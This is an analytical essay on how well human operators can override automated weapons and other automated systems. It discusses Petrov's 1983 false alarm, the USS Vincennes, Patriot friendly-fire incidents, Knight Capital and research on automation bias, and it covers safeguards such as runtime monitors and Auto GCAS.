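C-RAM made its first interception in March 2006 and its hundredth in late March 2008 (Rider, *Countering capability intercepts 100th rocket, mortar in Iraq*, 2008). The programme's director told Rider that the system had automatically aborted other possible engagements to protect friendly aircraft. American forces were still practising with C-RAM in October 2025 (DVIDS, *C-RAM Practice Live Fire Exercise*, 2025).

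In the remark, the director credited the software with protecting the aircraft but did not say how often an operator refused a target the software had accepted. Readers would need that figure to judge what the human check adds.

### The Soviet missile alarm of 1983

The best-known example of a person overruling a military computer comes from the Soviet Union. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of a command centre south of Moscow that monitored early-warning satellites. The system, which had entered service only the previous December, indicated that the United States had launched a missile, then four more.

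Petrov's crew checked the equipment and software and found no fault (Podvig, 2025, *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*). But the satellite's picture, which the crew could view separately from the computer's assessment, did not confirm a launch. Petrov told the next command centre that he thought the alarm was false. He knew the new system could be wrong, thought a surprise attack was unlikely, and doubted that the Americans would attack so weakly. "When people start a war they don't start it with only five missiles", he later said, in an article held by the National Security Archive. He could not relax until about 23 minutes later, when the missiles should have landed. Ground radars also showed nothing unusual (*Nuclear false alarm*, Physics Today).

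A safeguard against unwanted sunlight probably caused the false alarm. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) explain in *False alarm, nuclear danger* that the satellite viewed the American missile fields at a shallow angle so that the atmosphere would absorb this light. Close to the autumn equinox, the sun, the missile fields and the satellite lined up, and high clouds may have reflected sunlight that looked like the heat of missile engines. The three authors call this a guess, but it fits a Soviet commission's later finding that the software had misread the signal in difficult lighting.

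Scharre calls this perhaps the most frightening near-accident of all time, and says that Petrov "may have saved humanity from destruction". Podvig thinks Petrov judged well but that a catastrophe was extremely unlikely. Some popular accounts say that Petrov kept the alarm from his superiors, but in Podvig's reconstruction the computer had already sent it up the chain of command, probably as far as the General Staff. In an earlier article for the Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2022), Podvig counts at least three layers of command above Petrov's centre, any of which could have recognised the mistake.

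Soviet planners had also decided against launching missiles on a warning alone. They expected to absorb an attack and retaliate with whatever survived. If the leadership had believed the alarm, Podvig writes, it would at most have issued a preliminary command, which prepares the communication channels for a launch order. It would have had to wait until nuclear weapons exploded on Soviet territory before giving the launch order itself.

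Podvig's argument seems stronger than the popular story, because it relies on how the Soviet system worked and doesn't assume that every officer above Petrov would have believed the computer. It isn't conclusive, because the documents are sparse and leaders in a crisis might have departed from the plan. If Podvig is right, the case is evidence for loose coupling at least as much as for one man's judgement, since Petrov had time to assess the warning and his superiors had time to correct him if he was wrong.

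The case shows that a person can reject a false alarm by using knowledge the computer lacks. The satellite software did not include the idea that a war would start with more than five missiles. But one success is very little evidence of how often people succeed. Under Littlewood and Strigini's formula for someone with no other information, the chance of success next time is only two in three.

Petrov's reasoning could also have been wrong. A limited attack, or the first few missiles of a larger one, would have looked much the same as the false alarm. Dismissing a real attack for several minutes might have made little difference under the Soviet plan, because the forces did not need to launch before the missiles landed. A Patriot crew that dismisses a real missile, however, may be dead within a minute. Doubting a machine is therefore safer when the rest of the system can survive a wrong decision.

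A less famous incident better shows how often people refuse a false instruction. In the mid-1970s, a technical fault sent about thirty Soviet missile command centres an automatic order to go on combat alert. Podvig reports that staff at all but one recognised the mistake and ignored the order. This supports Scharre's claim that people are unlikely to all fail in the same way, as identical programs might. But one centre in about thirty obeyed, and at that rate about 33 of 1,000 independent weapon crews would act on a false order. The order also concerned only readiness. Faced with an order to fire, officers might be more careful or feel more pressure to obey.

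### When the weapon loses contact

A crew on a ship can supervise its weapons through cables, and can walk over and disable one if the software stops responding. The controllers of a distant drone have only a radio link. Since an enemy may jam it, the drone's designers have to decide beforehand what it will do without instructions. Scharre describes three settings:

| Setting | Targets a person approved earlier | Threats to the drone itself | New targets |
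|---|---|---|---|
| Fail-safe | May attack | Jamming or other non-lethal measures | May not attack |
| Fail-dangerous | May attack | Limited lethal force | May not attack |
| Fail-deadly | May attack | Lethal force | May attack |

Even on the fail-safe setting, the drone can still carry out an attack that someone approved before the link failed, and there might turn out to be a church at the coordinates. A stricter rule would make it abandon those attacks too, but then an enemy could protect any target by jamming the drone.

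The fail-dangerous setting lets a drone defend itself but not hunt for new targets, and Scharre thinks it may sometimes be justified. The setting's safety depends on what the drone treats as an attack. A drone that treated a radar lock as an attack could fire on its own side, as an American F-16 pilot did in 2003.

When a supervised weapon with the fail-deadly setting loses its link, nobody can stop it. In the earlier example, ten minutes of jamming would raise wrong attacks from four to eight per battery. The same jamming could also block IFF replies, making friendly aircraft harder to recognise. Scharre accepts that a fail-deadly weapon may sometimes put friendly forces at less risk overall. For example, if a remotely controlled battery were defending a ship against incoming missiles and stopped firing when it lost its link, the crew could be killed.

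An enemy could also break into the link and take over the weapon. Scharre still argues for keeping the link, because without it the owners would have no means of regaining control if malicious software got in during maintenance, perhaps on a USB stick. A takeover would do much more damage without the link, though it may be less likely.

A weapon that does not respond to commands can be a problem even if it never fires at the wrong target. Scharre, crediting Borrie, compares it to a "mad guard dog". Friendly forces would have to stay out of its range, as they would stay out of a minefield, but if the weapon were a drone, the area to avoid could move.

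Militaries may avoid some of these choices by placing the controller closer to the weapon. Scharre suggests sending drones ahead and controlling them from crewed aircraft that stay farther from the enemy's defences. Jam-resistant radios carry less data and have a shorter range, but a drone needs to send only a picture of the target and receive a yes or no. This keeps a person in the loop but brings that person nearer to the fighting, and designers still have to decide what the drone does if the short link fails too.

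## When human override fails

To override a weapon, a person has to notice that something is wrong, understand it well enough to choose a response, decide to act, and send a command, and the weapon then has to carry it out. The override fails if any of these five steps fails. If each step succeeds nine times out of ten, independently of the others, the override succeeds only about 59 per cent of the time (0.9⁵). Making one step perfect raises this to about 66 per cent.

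### A minute aboard a ship

Even a crew that gets every step right can override a weapon too late. Suppose a ship's air defences fire automatically while the crew monitors them. The radar detects a friendly jet 30 kilometres away, flying low towards the ship at 300 metres per second, and the computer labels it a missile.

A real missile would hit the ship after 100 seconds. The ship's own missiles fly at 900 metres per second, and the captain wants to destroy any attacker at least 6 kilometres away, so the last moment to launch is about 73 seconds after detection. But the first shot may miss. To leave time to see the miss and fire again, the system launches its first missile after 58 seconds. Meanwhile, the crew's time might go like this:

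| Step | Seconds taken | Seconds since detection |
|---|---|---|
| The radar and computer track and label the object | 10 | 10 |
| The crew notices that something is odd | 10 | 20 |
| They work out that the object is a friendly jet | 30 | 50 |
| The officer in charge decides to stop the attack | 10 | 60 |
| The command reaches the weapon | 2 | 62 |
| The weapon obeys | 1 | 63 |

The missile launches while the officer is still deciding, mainly because the crew took 30 seconds to understand the situation. If a better display let them recognise the jet in 20 seconds, the weapon would stop five seconds before it was due to launch the missile.

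The captain could also give up the second shot. The system could then wait until 73 seconds, and the crew would stop it with ten seconds to spare, but the ship would have only one chance to hit a real missile. Or the crew could abort the missile in flight, as Patriot operators can. Here the missile needs about ten seconds to reach the jet, so a command that took effect at 63 seconds would still be in time.

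The figures are invented, but the crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003 had only about a minute to decide.

### Staying alert

After the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, Major General Michael Vane, who commanded Fort Bliss in Texas, asked Army researchers how to make crews vigilant at the right moment. He described the crews' work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley, who led the study that followed, thinks nobody can do this job reliably. People who watch a machine that nearly always works become less vigilant. When something goes wrong, they are slower to notice it than people who were operating the machine by hand, and they need longer to take control. Watching is also tiring, because a more automated system often has more components for the operator to check.

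Hawley had warned the Army about this in an unpublished 1992 paper that applied existing research on automation to air defence. He later gave the paper to the Army's investigators, and one of their technical specialists told him that it had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot during OIF", the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Because Hawley wrote the warning eleven years earlier, it is better evidence than an explanation written afterwards. Still, the account is his own, and general warnings about automation fit many possible accidents. His conclusions come from long experience with one weapon and from other people's research, so they do not show how often a crew would miss a fault.

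The problem grows with the number of weapons one person supervises. An operator who checks 25 drones in turn, for six seconds each, takes two and a half minutes to check them all. If one drone develops a fault at a random moment, the operator will look at it 75 seconds later on average. With five drones, the average delay is 15 seconds. An alarm would draw the operator's attention immediately, but the software may not detect an interaction failure and so may not raise one.

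### Trusting the machine

An alert operator may still believe a wrong label. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, and time pressure makes it worse. UNIDIR lists accidents from this cause in aviation and medicine, and cites experts who find that once a computer has given people an answer, they tend to disregard contradictory information or not look for it.

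Success can strengthen the habit of trusting automation. According to Hawley, there were anecdotal reports of Patriots nearly firing on friendly aircraft in the 1991 Gulf War, but the Army was very pleased with the system after the war, became complacent and taught crews to trust its automatic mode.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports what is probably the largest experiment on automation bias in a military setting, a survey of about 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Each participant had to say whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, participants did ten more with the aircraft's features partly or wholly hidden and a time limit of seven or ten seconds.

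In most rounds, participants gave an answer and then received advice, which they could follow or ignore. The researchers randomly varied whether the source was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether the adviser had undergone "extensive testing and training" or was still in training, and whether the advice was right. Participants changed their answer 23 per cent of the time.

That figure understates how often people deferred to the adviser. Because half the advice was wrong, at random, about half of it would have contradicted a participant's first answer, however accurate the participant was. If people changed their minds only when the adviser disagreed, they did so in roughly 46 per cent of disagreements.

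Horowitz and Kahn expected people who knew a little about AI to trust it most. They combined measures of three kinds of background into an index. The table gives the estimated chance that a participant changed an answer after advice from an AI.

| Background in AI | Familiarity | Knowledge | Experience | Combined index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest level | 19% | 22% | 20% | 20% |
| Level at which switching peaked | 29% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
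| Highest level | 22% | 16% | 18% | 16% |

The pattern fits their theory, although the differences are modest. Self-confidence also mattered. People who got every practice round right changed their answers after AI advice 18 per cent of the time, while those who got none right did so more than 25 per cent of the time. Describing the AI as thoroughly tested raised the rate of changed answers by less than two percentage points, so telling operators that a system is unproven may not make them much more careful.

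This is weaker evidence of bias than it appears, because the main measure counts every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right. Participants also had good reason to take advice, since they averaged only 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, and guessing would have averaged 2.5. Trained operators should have better judgement of their own to compare with the machine's advice.

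The experiment may understate the danger, because participants committed to an answer before they saw the advice, while a Patriot operator sees the computer's label first and may never form an independent opinion. Asking operators for their own judgement before showing them the label might help, if there is time.

### The USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655

Crews can also misread correct information from a machine. On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai. Within about seven minutes, the cruiser fired two missiles at the airliner, killing all 290 people on board.

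In the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), a review by Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reconstructs what the ship's crew knew. The airliner had left an airfield that Iranian fighters also used, 27 minutes after any scheduled departure. It was closing on the ship at five to six miles a minute and did not answer repeated radio warnings. Captain Will Rogers had less than five minutes to decide whether to fire. During that time he was also directing a battle with the gunboats. One of his guns had stopped working, and the ship had heeled over in a sharp turn at 30 knots.

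The first serious mistake was identifying the airliner as an Iranian F-14 fighter. The airliner was transmitting a civilian IFF code, but an operator also detected a military code that American intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s. His equipment received replies from a set distance, which he had to adjust by hand as the target moved. He had first set it to the area around Bandar Abbas, so the military code may have come from another aircraft. He announced that the target was an F-14. One officer suggested that it might be a commercial aircraft, but nobody else in the room questioned the identification.

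The second mistake concerned altitude. Rogers received correct figures until the airliner was about 15 miles away. Then the sailor who relayed such information reported that it was descending, as an attacking fighter might. Three others agreed with him, though perhaps not independently. Rogers decided to fire 20 to 30 seconds after the first of these reports. The airliner was above 13,000 feet and climbing, and the ship's combat system, Aegis, had recorded this accurately.

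Ding traces the altitude mistake to the way Aegis presented its data. The display showed the current altitude but not whether it was rising or falling. To find out during a battle, an operator had to compare readings taken at different times, in his head or on a scratch pad. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, the company that built Aegis, had served on ships with similar systems in Vietnam. He recalls pushing for an indicator of changing altitude in the 1970s and screaming at his boss about it. After the shootdown, Crowe recommended that the Navy look into showing "ascending" or "descending" on the ship's large display.

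There are two main explanations for how the crew got the direction wrong. They may have mistaken the falling distance to the airliner for a falling altitude, or there may have been an interaction failure between two ships. Aegis gives every object a track number, and the Vincennes had numbered the airliner 4474. A nearby ship, the USS Sides, had numbered it 4131. According to a reconstruction by a naval officer, Kristen Ann Dotterway, Aegis may have automatically adopted the second number and attached 4474 to an American aircraft that was landing on a carrier in the Gulf of Oman. Anyone who then asked for the altitude of 4474 would have received the American aircraft's altitude instead of the airliner's. Ding argues that the system should at least have alerted the crew when it changed a number.

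Crowe doubted that the altitude report was decisive. He wrote that even a climbing aircraft at that distance could have attacked, and that the remaining evidence still pointed to a threat. He was defending his own service, and he had himself given the public a false account at first. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reports both his early statement that the aircraft was diving at more than 500 miles per hour outside its normal corridor and the inquiry's finding that it was climbing inside the corridor at no more than 475. But if Crowe was right about the altitude, the incident weakens the case for human override even further, because a better display would have corrected the crew's understanding without changing the captain's decision.

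Aegis did not fire by itself that day, and the people who might have acted as a fail-safe made the decisive errors. This accident therefore differs from one in which an operator accepts a computer's false alarm. A person who supervises a machine to correct its mistakes can also introduce errors when the machine is right.

People can also repeat such mistakes quickly. On the morning of 2 March 2026, friendly fire brought down three American F-15Es over Kuwait, though all six crew members survived. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reported that suspicion had moved from ground-based missiles to at least one Kuwaiti fighter. Sources told The Wall Street Journal that an initial report found a single Kuwaiti fighter had shot down all three, but *Iran conflict 2026* (Binnie, 2026), an article on an Iranian television interview of 17 June,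 still described this claim as uncorroborated. The Iranian pilots interviewed said their own raid had confused the Kuwaitis, but they are an interested party.

If the initial report is right, one person made the same wrong decision three times, and presumably had a chance to reconsider before each shot. A former American fighter pilot told the magazine that the normal procedure is to query an aircraft's transponder and, if there is no friendly reply, to identify the aircraft by eye. It is not known whether the F-15Es' transponders were on.

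### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, a program at Knight Capital, a New Jersey broker that handled about a tenth of trading in American shares, went wrong as the market opened. Staff took about 45 minutes to stop it, and speed was only part of the problem. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the failure in detail.

Knight's router split each customer order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. An old function in the router, Power Peg, kept sending small orders until a counter showed that it had filled the customer's order. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its computers. In 2005 programmers moved the counter to another part of the router. Power Peg would now keep sending orders after it had filled the customer's order, but the programmers did not retest it.

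In July 2012 Knight installed new code to take part in a New York Stock Exchange programme. The new code reused the switch that had once turned on Power Peg. A technician copied it to seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth, and nobody checked his work. When orders with the switch set reached that server, they started Power Peg.

Knight had an early warning. From about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". Nobody acted on them before trading began at 9:30, because Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and staff did not usually read them.

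When the market opened, senior staff quickly saw large holdings building up in one account. They did not know where the holdings came from, because the account collected unmatched trades from several sources. The monitoring program did not show the account's $2 million limit or raise an alarm when the holdings passed it. The program also fell behind as trading increased.

Knight had no procedure for such an emergency, so its technicians tried to find the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Orders on those servers then started Power Peg too, which made the problem worse.

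While processing 212 customer orders, the router made 4 million trades in 154 companies' shares, totaling more than 397 million shares. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million per minute of the failure.

Staff at Knight noticed the trouble almost at once but could not understand it. They could have stopped the trades anyway by disconnecting the router. If the losses had grown evenly, doing so after five minutes would have limited them to about $51 million. A rule to stop first and diagnose later would have let them act before completing the diagnosis, the hardest of the five steps.

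Such a rule suits a broker because disconnecting a router does little harm. It would also suit a patrol drone that can turn round and go home. But halting the defences of a ship under missile attack may kill the crew. The crew therefore has to find out whether the threat is real before it can safely stop the weapon, and must do so when it has the least time.

### Sending a command that works

At Knight, the servers executed the technicians' command exactly as given, but the technicians did not know what it would do. The order to bring the Patriot launchers to ready, which led to Lieutenant White's death, failed in much the same way. After the Gettysburg fired on friendly jets, however, nobody gave an effective command for almost five minutes.

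The controls can cause errors. Ding quotes Hawley on an early Patriot interface so sensitive that "an insect could land on it even and change the settings". The Army fielded it anyway because it had already spent the money. Ding also reports that drones have crashed because buttons for different settings looked too alike. A stop control has to be easy to use in a panic but hard to use by accident. Designers cannot fully satisfy both demands, and accidentally stopping an air defence battery could be as deadly as failing to stop it when necessary.

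Some weapons cannot receive commands. UNIDIR notes that a commander might choose this because radio signals could reveal an attack to the enemy. The commander then gives up the override to preserve surprise, and better operator training could not restore it.

### Two objections to relying on the operator

UNIDIR objects to relying on teams of people and machines partly because people are slow. It also argues that designers fall for a "substitution myth", the belief that a machine can take over part of a job and leave the rest unchanged. In practice, automation gives the operator a new job, so someone who used to aim and fire now has to know what the software is doing, predict what it will do next and recognise when it is wrong.

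UNIDIR identifies three conditions that make surprises especially likely: the machine acts without a new instruction, its user does not fully understand how it works, and it gives little information about what it is doing or about to do. All three were present at Knight. They can also cause accidents when nothing has broken, as has happened with aircraft autopilots.

Perrow's worry that backups tempt people to take risks also applies to human override. UNIDIR describes operators who relax because the machine seems capable, but commanders may become less careful too. They might send a weapon they have doubts about into a crowded area because someone is there to stop it. The override would then be part of the reason that people there needed protection.

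An override can still be useful despite these problems. One that works half the time halves the harm it guards against, as long as commanders do not use the weapon more freely because they have the override.

A second objection is that human override can misdirect blame after an accident. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares operators to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. When an automated system fails, she argues, the nearest person tends to take the blame, even if they had little real control. This protects the technology and the organisations behind it. It can also make another accident more likely, because an institution that has found someone to blame has less reason to redesign the system.

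The Patriot and Vincennes cases offer partial support. Hawley thought the reprimand recommended over White's death was unwarranted because the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do. Ding found that the Navy's report on the Vincennes refers to Captain Rogers more than 70 times and to the crew's experience nearly 20 times, but never to RCA. He found a similar pattern after the USS John McCain hit an oil tanker in 2017, killing ten sailors. The Navy first blamed the crew, and later investigations found problems with the ship's navigation software.

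But the Vincennes does not fit Elish's account neatly. Crowe cleared Rogers and persuaded the defense secretary to withdraw a mild censure of another crew member. He mostly blamed Iran, for starting the gunboat fight and letting an airliner fly into it. Institutions also sometimes look beyond the operator. Ding describes how the Army began a "Patriot Vigilance Project" to examine whether crews were alert and disciplined enough. After studying 20 years of the Patriot's history, the project's researchers warned against blaming operators too much and pointed to faulty ideas in the original design.

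Operators can also be partly to blame. A Newsweek investigation, which Ding cites, reported that one senior officer on the Vincennes disliked computers and covered his screen with sticky notes. But someone had to assign him to that post and certify that he could do the job.

### Better displays, training and crews

Those who want to keep a person in charge can answer that most of these failures have remedies. Better displays may be the simplest. An arrow beside the altitude would have shown the Vincennes crew whether the airliner was climbing or descending, and if Dotterway's reconstruction is right, a message about the changed track number might have prevented the confusion. Both changes would shorten the time needed to understand the situation, which is the longest step in the ship example. But designers have to know which facts a crew will need, because displaying every useful fact would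 make the important ones harder to find.

Training is harder to fix. Hawley writes that before 2003, Patriot crews practised set drills until they could perform them correctly. The Army's own board later criticised this approach. He wants operators to practise on difficult cases so that they learn from experience when to trust the system. After the shootdowns, the Army added such cases and taught trainees to question the computer's labels.

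By 2017 he still thought the improvement was inadequate. Training was not much longer, and soldiers moved to other posts before they had mastered the job. In tests of new Patriot software, crews still made the kinds of mistakes they had made in 2003, especially when something unexpected happened. He concluded that a weapon with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic, whatever its official mode. Training also has limits, because people are most needed in situations that nobody has thought to rehearse.

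Exercises can hide this limit if they are too predictable. Ding reports that in sea tests of Aegis before the Vincennes shootdown, crews could work out roughly when a threat would appear, where it would come from and what kind it would be. When an aircraft left the test area, for example, they knew something was about to happen. A crew that performs well with such warnings may still fail to notice trouble without them.

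After the Vincennes shootdown, Crowe wanted a senior officer to confirm important reports, such as one that an aircraft was descending, before the captain relied on them. This check would take a few seconds and would work best if the officer read the figure from the display himself, since just hearing the same report would add little.

Commanders can also move the decision to someone with a wider view. After White's death in 2003, the Air Force barred Patriot batteries from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. This protected friendly aircraft, but Hawley says it effectively took the Patriots out of the fight, because a ballistic missile often arrives before permission does. No more missiles came, so the delay did no harm. Hawley still favours a high level of automation against a mass missile attack, which could overwhelm an operator who insisted on checking every shot.

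In his 2018 book *Army of None*, Scharre argues that much depends on a crew's culture, and contrasts Patriot crews' trust in the machine with the habits of the Navy's Aegis crews. In his account, Aegis crews decide beforehand how much the system may do by itself on each mission, rehearse with those settings and treat its shots as their own decisions. They therefore exercise their judgement before an emergency, when they have time to think. This is a good way to deal with having only seconds to act, provided that the planners foresee the kind of situation the crew will meet.

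The contrast has looked weaker since the Aegis cruiser Gettysburg shot down a friendly jet in 2024, because investigators found that its crew had also relied too much on technology. Good habits may well protect an Aegis crew, but they depend on regular practice together, which the Gettysburg's crew had lacked and which a navy can easily cut when ships or fuel are short.

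## Safeguards that do not depend on a human reacting in time

A crew that sets its weapon's limits before a mission has hours to think instead of seconds. Engineers can build some of those limits into the weapon, so that it stops at a set point whether or not anyone is watching. They can also add devices that check the weapon's commands as it runs and block dangerous ones.

### Limits set before launch

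*A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, by Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues, lists range, duration and payload among the features that make an autonomous weapon hazardous. On long missions far from the control station, operators know less about the weapon's surroundings and respond more slowly. The paper's measures for reducing the risk include geofencing (confining a weapon to an area marked on a digital map), time limits, and programming the weapon not to attack in populated areas.

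A time limit on each flight can keep wrong attacks as low as a human operator can. In the earlier example of a drone searching for enemy radars, a human controller kept wrong attacks down to about 0.2 in a 24-hour flight. With no controller and a two-hour limit, the drone would also make about 0.2 per flight, because it finds a friendly radar that it would attack about once every ten hours. But launching it twelve times in a row would bring the total back to more than two wrong attacks a day. The limit therefore helps only if somebody reviews each flight before the next launch, though the review can take an hour.

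A cap on the number of shots works faster. In the example used for the damage formula, an air defence battery fired four missiles at friendly aircraft before its crew could stop it. If the battery had needed new approval after two missiles, it would have stopped at two without any action by the crew.

Limits on how long a weapon operates, where it operates and how many shots it fires depend only on a clock, a position and a counter. A limit on the type of target depends on the software that classifies targets, which may be the part that has failed. The Patriots in Iraq in 2003 had no role against aircraft, but they shot down two because the display showed missiles. Scharre notes that the supervised autonomous weapons in use when he wrote attacked objects and vehicles, not people. That restriction also depends on the weapon's ability to distinguish people from objects and vehicles.

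### Interlocks and no-fire zones

An interlock blocks an action until some condition holds, as when a microwave oven will not run with its door open. A launcher might be built to fire only when a radar and a separate camera both detect the target. The people who release an interlock have to understand what it is blocking. Standby status on the Patriot launchers was an interlock, and Lieutenant White died because an officer lifted it without realising that the computer would then fire.

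The C-RAM base defence system uses no-fire zones that move with friendly aircraft. Each zone is only as accurate as the aircraft's reported position. If the report is ten seconds late, a fast jet may already have flown out of its zone.

A fixed corridor protects returning aircraft without relying on the battery to locate them or on their transponders to work. The Defense Science Board recommended such corridors after 2003. But an enemy who discovered the route could send missiles along it, so planners would have to keep changing it. They would have to tell every pilot and battery about each change, and some might not receive the message.

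### A simple monitor for a complex controller

Engineers often cannot verify the software that performs best, but they can still use it if a much simpler program, which they have verified, is ready to take over. In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha calls this "using simplicity to control complexity".

Sha explains the idea with two programs that sort lists, a fast one that is unverified and a slow one that has been proved correct. The fast program runs first and can rearrange the items but not add, delete or change any. A checker then tests whether the items are in order. If they are not, or if the fast program takes too long, the slow one sorts the list, so the final list is correct whatever errors the fast program contains.

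Checking a command to an aircraft or drone is harder, because there may be no way to tell whether a particular turn is correct. But a monitor can check whether the turn would leave the aircraft in a position from which a backup controller could keep it safe. This design is called Simplex, and it repeats four steps many times a second:

1. The complex controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor predicts the state that the command would lead to a moment later.
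3. The monitor checks whether that state lies in the safe region.
4. If it does, the command goes through unchanged. If not, the backup controller's command replaces it.

*A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) expresses the rule in a formula, which in slightly simpler notation is

*u*(*x*) = *u*₁(*x*) if *φ*(*x*) is in *C*, and *u*₂(*x*) otherwise,

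where *x* is the present state, *u*₁ the complex controller's command, *φ* the state it would lead to, *C* the safe region and *u*₂ the backup's command.

A system can already be unsafe before anything has gone wrong. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything but can no longer stop in time.

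Imagine a drone that must not cross a border. It flies towards the border at 20 metres per second and can brake at 4 metres per second squared, so it needs 20² / (2 × 4) = 50 metres to stop. The monitor checks once a second:

| Distance to border (metres) | Distance a second later if the drone flies on | Distance needed to stop | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 | 50 | Command passes |
| 80 | 60 | 50 | Command passes |
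| 60 | 40 | 50 | Backup brakes |

The drone starts braking 60 metres from the border and stops 10 metres short of it. If the monitor triggered braking only at the border, the drone would stop 50 metres inside the other country.

Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers do not have to verify the monitor again when they change the complex controller. This is a considerable advantage for a force that updates its software every few days or uses a weapon with a neural network that nobody can verify.

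The guarantee holds only while the monitor's model of the machine is accurate. If a strong tailwind halved the drone's braking, the drone would need 100 metres to stop and would stop 40 metres past the border. Engineers could assume the weaker braking from the start, but the drone would then have to turn back earlier on calm days too.

Sha sets three conditions for the simple part: faults in the complex software must not be able to corrupt it, it must run in time, and it must keep working despite every fault the engineers have allowed for. He cites the Boeing 777. Its advanced control software has a backup based on the Boeing 747's, which had been in use for over 25 years. The advanced software should keep the aircraft within the range that the backup can handle. *Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers* (Mehmood, Bak and colleagues, 2021) proposes a variant with checks during operation, so engineers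 do not have to verify even the backup beforehand.

Most monitors check for physical dangers such as collisions. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a monitor that also checks whether a command would take a vehicle into a restricted region or leave it unable to finish its journey. A weapon could use similar checks to enforce a border drawn on a map, but engineers cannot define "friendly aircraft" as a region of space. If the weapon's radar and IFF data mislabel a friendly aircraft, a monitor that relies on the same data will mislabel it too.

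### The F-16 that pulled itself up

In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. Hobbs and colleagues recount that his jet fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor, watching from another jet, ordered him to recover as he passed 12,500 feet, and again at 11,000 and 9,000. The instructor had understood the problem and acted, but only the student could carry out the order, and he was unconscious.

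Around the time of the third call, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) took over and pulled the jet out of its dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system compares the jet's path with a digital map of the terrain. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, it waits until the last moment, then rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. Acting earlier would leave more margin but interrupt pilots flying low on purpose.

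JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system* quotes a company executive who credits the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) with saving at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. The maker's page gives the same total since late 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 F-16s, perhaps because the page is older. *Keeping the warfighter safe* (Fabara, 2012) reports 34 F-16 crashes of the kind the system is designed to prevent, with 24 deaths, between 1992 and 2004. The US Navy plans to install the system on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

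The tests behind this record were fairly modest. Air Combat Command reports 1,670 automatic pull-ups without a failure, which by the 3/*n* rule means only that the failure rate is probably below about 1 in 560. That is more than enough for this job, because without the system the jet would almost certainly crash. The Air Force Reserve Command says testers still correct problems that crews find in service.

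Auto GCAS is a good argument against making a machine wait for human approval in every emergency. It is a weaker argument against human override, because a conscious pilot can still override the system. The pilot is on the loop, and the machine can safely act first because pulling up is almost always right for a jet that is about to hit the ground. An air defence battery has no equally safe action, since both firing and holding fire can kill friendly forces.

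Two incidents in Taiwan show the limits of both human reactions and automatic safeguards. In December 2025 an F-16 pilot passed out and his jet fell from 20,000 feet to 6,000, but he woke after repeated calls from his wingman and landed safely, according to NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026). A month later another Taiwanese F-16 crashed into the sea. Taiwan's jets did not yet have the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), but a former instructor warned against blaming its absence. He said the system gets data from the jet's mission computer and could not have acted if that computer had failed.

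### Five seconds without trading

In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, the E-Mini's price began to recover after an automatic five-second halt, although the mutual fund's program was still selling. Nobody could have diagnosed the crash in five seconds, so the halt probably helped by interrupting programs that were reacting to each other's latest trades. One recovery does not prove this, since buyers might have returned anyway.

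Regulators later introduced additional automatic trading halts, called circuit breakers, for shares whose prices fall too fast. Scharre reports that falling prices triggered a handful of halts on an average day and more than 1,000 on one day in August 2015. Small flash crashes continued, so the halts seem to contain the crashes without preventing them.

An exchange can tolerate many false alarms because each one interrupts trading only briefly. A similar pause in a ship's defences is more dangerous the closer an incoming missile is. A missile flying at 300 metres per second takes 100 seconds to cover 30 kilometres, so a five-second pause at that distance uses up a twentieth of the time available. At three kilometres, the same pause uses up half the remaining time.

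### When safeguards cause trouble

Each added safeguard is another part that can interact with the rest, which is why Perrow objects to backups in Scott Sagan's comparison. The valve that stuck open at Three Mile Island was a safety device, and a third of the water in the reactor core escaped through it.

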